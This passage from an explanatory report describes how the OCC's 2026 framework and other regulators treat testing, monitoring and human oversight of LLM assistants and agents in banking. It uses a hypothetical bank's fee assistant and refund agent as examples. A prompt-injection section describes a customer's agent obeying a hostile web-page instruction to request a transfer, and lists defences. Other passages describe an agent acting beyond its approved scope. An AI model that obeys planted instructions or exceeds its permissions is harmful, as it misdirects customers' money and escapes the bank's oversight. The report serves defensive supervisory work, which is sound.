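| An unsupported factual claim | Experts, 800 live conversations | 0.6% |
| A critical error | Experts, 722 segments of live conversations | 0.7% |
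| Any error in the advice | Experts, live conversations | 9.3% |
| An unsupported or distorted claim, or a broken rule | GPT-5.5, text answers in 500 harder test cases | 8.6% |

The 95% interval for critical errors was 0.3% to 1.6%, well below the company's limit of 5%. After the eight-day trial of the final version, Stoianov and colleagues monitored the agent for about five weeks, and trained assessors continue to check its answers. A bank should be wary of adopting the 5% limit, because it would allow up to 2,500 critical errors in 50,000 daily conversations.

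## What bank supervisors say about testing and monitoring these systems

Ryt Bank and T-Tech each set their own error limits. The OCC has not set one for American banks that use LLMs and agents, but it has described what its examiners may look at. *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on November 4, contains this framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide for banks and their vendors, *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), it is the first framework specifically for AI from a federal bank regulator.

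The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal agencies used to call artificial intelligence, following an executive order from the autumn of 2026. The term therefore covers Northmere's fee assistant, although it usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the agencies left out of SR 26-2 in April.

### The status of the framework

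The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners. It has 16 components, such as testing and privacy, grouped under six headings. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If Northmere's assistant misstates a fee, that is a compliance problem, just as it would be if a branch employee did. The OCC expects to update the November framework regularly.

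Banks should still read the framework closely, as the National Law Review advises. Examiners who use it to plan their work will probably ask about the subjects it covers.

### Four tiers of risk

The framework's main principle is that controls could tighten as the potential consequences of a failure increase. The OCC writes that a simple rules-based agent able to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

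Examiners can consider seven factors, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). They are the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and whether the system comes from a vendor. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four tiers and the OCC's examples. The last column below applies them to Northmere:

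| Tier | Typical system | OCC's examples | At Northmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts with some autonomy, has a high impact and is hard to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds | A refund agent that can pay any account |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers that an agent initiates | The fee assistant |
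| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data | Document summaries for credit memos | A tool that summarises loan files |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Productivity tools, general questions from employees | A drafting tool for staff |

Northmere's refund agent is hard to assign to a tier. If its tool can only return a fee to the account that paid it, a wrong refund is small and the bank can often reverse it, which suggests tier 2. But the agent moves money without approval, so an examiner could reasonably choose tier 1. According to the National Law Review, the OCC doesn't mandate a formula for combining the factors or assign fixed controls to each tier.

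A system's tier can also change while its model stays the same. Steptoe points out that giving an agent more authority or access to customer data may change its risk considerably. The OCC puts general coding help in tier 4 but coding help for changes to internal code or data access in tier 2. A bank that classifies its tools once, by product name, would miss such differences.

### Validation and monitoring

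Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for language models, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but the OCC does not simply extend SR 26-2 to them. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks because, for example, a system's outputs vary randomly or the bank relies on models that a vendor keeps updating.

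According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating such systems only once may not be enough. If the vendor replaces the LLM in June, Northmere's validation report from March no longer describes the system in use. The National Law Review reports that a bank generally remains accountable for what it outsources, including when its vendor has built the product on another company's model.

Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adjust its monitoring metrics and alert thresholds according to a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may also cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, since averages can hide rare errors.

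The same component mentions "in-line real time observability", which appears to mean watching a system while it works. At Northmere, one such check would compare the account in each refund request with the customer's own accounts before the payment goes out. A monthly report on failure rates would come too late to stop that payment.

### Testing and human oversight

According to the National Law Review, the framework lists "LLM-as-a-judge" testing alongside adversarial, red-team and subjective testing. Subjective testing presumably relies on people's opinions of quality. Morrison Foerster adds that the suitable range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is.

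None of this requires a bank to keep hallucinations below a certain rate or to show that its judge agrees with experts. The lack of figures is consistent with the OCC's general policy on guidance, which says the agency intends to limit numerical thresholds and to make clear that any it does use are examples and not requirements.

Northmere could still give an examiner its judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of conversations experts labelled to estimate them, and the kinds of error the judge tends to miss. This would be more useful than a statement that the bank "uses LLM-as-a-judge testing", which names a recognised method but gives no evidence that it works.

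The OCC also suggests that banks write down what a system is for, so that they can test whether it stays within its limits. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC as preferring boundaries stated "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, "The agent helps customers with fees" would be hard to test. A better version would be "The agent may read only the logged-in customer's accounts and may refund a fee once, to the account that paid it."

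Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. By that standard, the refund agent that opened account 4417 may have failed even though it refunded the right customer.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" reviews an output or action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". An employee who had to approve 2,000 refunds in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each, which could be enough to check the amount but not to read the complaint and the trace.

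A bank may therefore need to prove that its reviewers check the agent's work before approving it. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help. An approval rate of 100% could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer isn't reading, and seeded test cases would help the bank tell which.

### Prompt injection

The OCC names prompt injection as a cybersecurity threat, along with data and model poisoning, model extraction and leaks of sensitive information, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could do damage.

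This is close to OWASP's advice to limit what an agent can do. The framework's controls include giving the agent only the permissions it needs, limiting how often it can act, and adding kill switches and "circuit breakers", which stop it automatically when activity crosses a set limit. For example, Northmere could use a circuit breaker to stop the agent if total refunds in an hour exceed $5,000.

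The OCC draws attention to systems that stay operational while taking inappropriate actions. For example, a refund agent could respond quickly and return no errors while paying the wrong people, and software that only monitors for outages would miss this.

The framework also covers AI agents that belong to customers or other outsiders. Suppose a customer's agent asks Northmere to make a transfer after reading a hostile instruction on a web page. Northmere's systems might detect only a valid login and an ordinary request. Crowell & Moring suggests that banks assess their methods for identifying such agents, limiting their transactions and revoking their access.

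Testing can show whether these limits work, but it may not determine who pays for a loss. Under Regulation E, which covers errors in electronic transfers, the bank may have to decide whether the customer authorised the payment. Crowell & Moring write that giving an agent access does not by itself determine this. The customer's instructions and the access method also matter, so the bank would need records of both.

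### Wrong fees and rates

The OCC is most specific about hallucinations that reach customers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the agency's concern about outputs that are "materially inaccurate, misleading, or inconsistent with product terms". The OCC mentions hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies.

This standard is more about truth than faithfulness. The OCC treats an outdated overdraft fee as a compliance problem, but a bank that monitors only faithfulness would miss it.

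The suggested safeguards are to limit what a system may state automatically, require verification where a mistake would matter more, and correct errors promptly. Northmere could have ordinary software insert the current fee from the system that charges it, so that the LLM explains the fee but never chooses the number. This would prevent most invented prices, though the LLM could still omit a condition or refer to the wrong product.

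After an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has finished putting things right. If Northmere's assistant quoted the old overdraft fee to 1,500 customers a day for ten days, the bank would have 15,000 conversations to examine. If 1,000 of those customers paid a $30 charge after being told it would be $20, refunding the difference would cost only $10,000, but the bank couldn't make the refunds unless it had kept the assistant's answers and could link them to later charges.

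The National Law Review recommends preserving the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals and system changes needed to reconstruct important outputs, but the framework's privacy component also covers data minimisation, retention and deletion. Northmere's logs would contain account details and whatever else customers typed, so it would make sense to set a fixed retention period, restrict access to the logs and remove details that reviewers don't need.

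Quoting a false fee can also break existing law. American law forbids unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices in consumer finance, and using AI doesn't change the standard for a violation. Legal 500 expects such errors to increase banks' exposure to claims under this law. The framework therefore doesn't create a new duty to quote the right fee.

### What examiners can ask and enforce

All three federal banking agencies were asking about banks' AI controls without waiting for the framework, according to an October 2026 Reuters report cited by Crowell & Moring. CIMCON claims that 72% of banks can't answer examiners' questions about AI systems. The company sells tools for this purpose, so the figure is weak evidence of how prepared banks are.

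In response to SR 26-2, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicted that examiners would ask how a bank tests and monitors generative and agentic AI, and who provides effective challenge. Northmere could answer the first question with its reference set, adversarial results and corrected failure rates. To answer the second, it would need people who understand these tests and have enough standing to delay a release.

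An unsatisfactory answer doesn't automatically lead to a formal finding. Examiners' main tool for telling a bank to fix a problem is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). Under OCC and FDIC rules that took effect on November 2, examiners can issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring explain that neither a departure from the framework nor a possible future legal violation is enough on its own.

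These are plausible outcomes for Northmere, although an examiner's decision would depend on the facts:

| What the examiner finds | Likely basis for an MRA? |
|---|---|
| The bank never measured how many errors its judge misses | Not by itself |
| The assistant misquoted fees in a way that broke consumer law | Yes, an actual violation |
| An agent can make large payments to any account without approval | Possibly, if the financial risk is material |

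The first case is a weakness in this arrangement. A bank with a poor detector is less likely to discover that its assistant misleads customers, so examiners may also lack evidence of a violation. Many small overcharges can also harm customers without threatening the bank's finances. Examiners can still raise concerns informally, but they have less power to insist on better testing before harm occurs.

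Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. However, banks need to know what counts as a violation, and an examiner's personal preference for a certain test is a poor basis for a formal finding.

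### Other authorities

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework in September 2026 that gives state examiners a risk-based approach to AI, according to Steptoe. New York's financial regulator issued an advisory in May, which Crowell & Moring report mentions additional testing and human oversight of AI-generated code before a firm deploys it.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles took effect in May 2024. They define a model as a quantitative method but allow its outputs to be qualitative. A fee assistant that returns sentences is therefore more likely to count as a model under these principles than under SR 26-2, and so more likely to be subject to the usual demands for validation and monitoring. But the principles contain no test designed for hallucination or prompt injection.

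The Hong Kong Monetary Authority named hallucination in an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection. It told banks to keep a person in the loop during the early stages of customer-facing uses. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, names hallucination in its 2026 oversight report and suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the OCC's framework. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems, which include an appropriate level of accuracy and protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the act sets no minimum for all systems. These duties would cover Northmere's credit score but generally not its fee assistant,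 even though the bank has more trouble checking the assistant's answers.

### The dispute over fixed standards

Those who favour flexible guidance argue that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in spring 2026 that AI's rapid evolution reinforced the need for adaptable guidance, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators are signalling that definitive guidance is impractical while AI changes this quickly, but argues that banks must still face the risks.

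Good evidence supports the concern about speed. The best score on Sierra's simulated banking tasks roughly doubled within months, so a pass mark set in March 2026 could have been far too low by the autumn. A single limit on hallucinations would also be hard to apply. T-Tech's referral agent, for example, would have passed or failed a 3% limit depending on which errors the experts counted.

The American Banker article criticizing the April guidance agrees that applying the old rules rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. It supports removing a framework that doesn't fit, but objects that the agencies didn't replace it. A bank could then spend heavily on controls that an examiner later finds inadequate, or do very little and leave its customers to discover the errors.

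According to the article, calling a document "guidance" also may not settle how much force it has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Banks had treated it as a requirement. The OCC's framework could acquire similar weight if examiners used it as a checklist, despite its instructions not to.

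The November framework addresses some of this criticism. Banks now know that the OCC is interested in rare failures, agents' permissions and false statements about fees. They still don't know how much testing is enough, and a small bank may find that harder to work out than a large one with its own specialists.

Regulators could require every bank with a customer-facing assistant to record what it counts as an error, how it chose the conversations it checked and how many known failures its detector missed. This would be more specific than open-ended guidance and, unlike a fixed error rate, would not go out of date whenever a better model appeared. It would take banks time and wouldn't guarantee accurate answers, but it would let an examiner tell whether a reported failure rate of 1% is real or comes from a detector that misses most failures.

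In April, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC promised a joint request for public input, which would be a natural place to discuss this. The joint request is separate from the FDIC's own request about examinations of banks' information technology. CIMCON wrote later in 2026 that the agencies had published no timeline for the joint request. Steptoe's mid-November outline of the regulatory background includes the April guidance and the state framework but not the joint request, so the agencies had probably not issued it by then.
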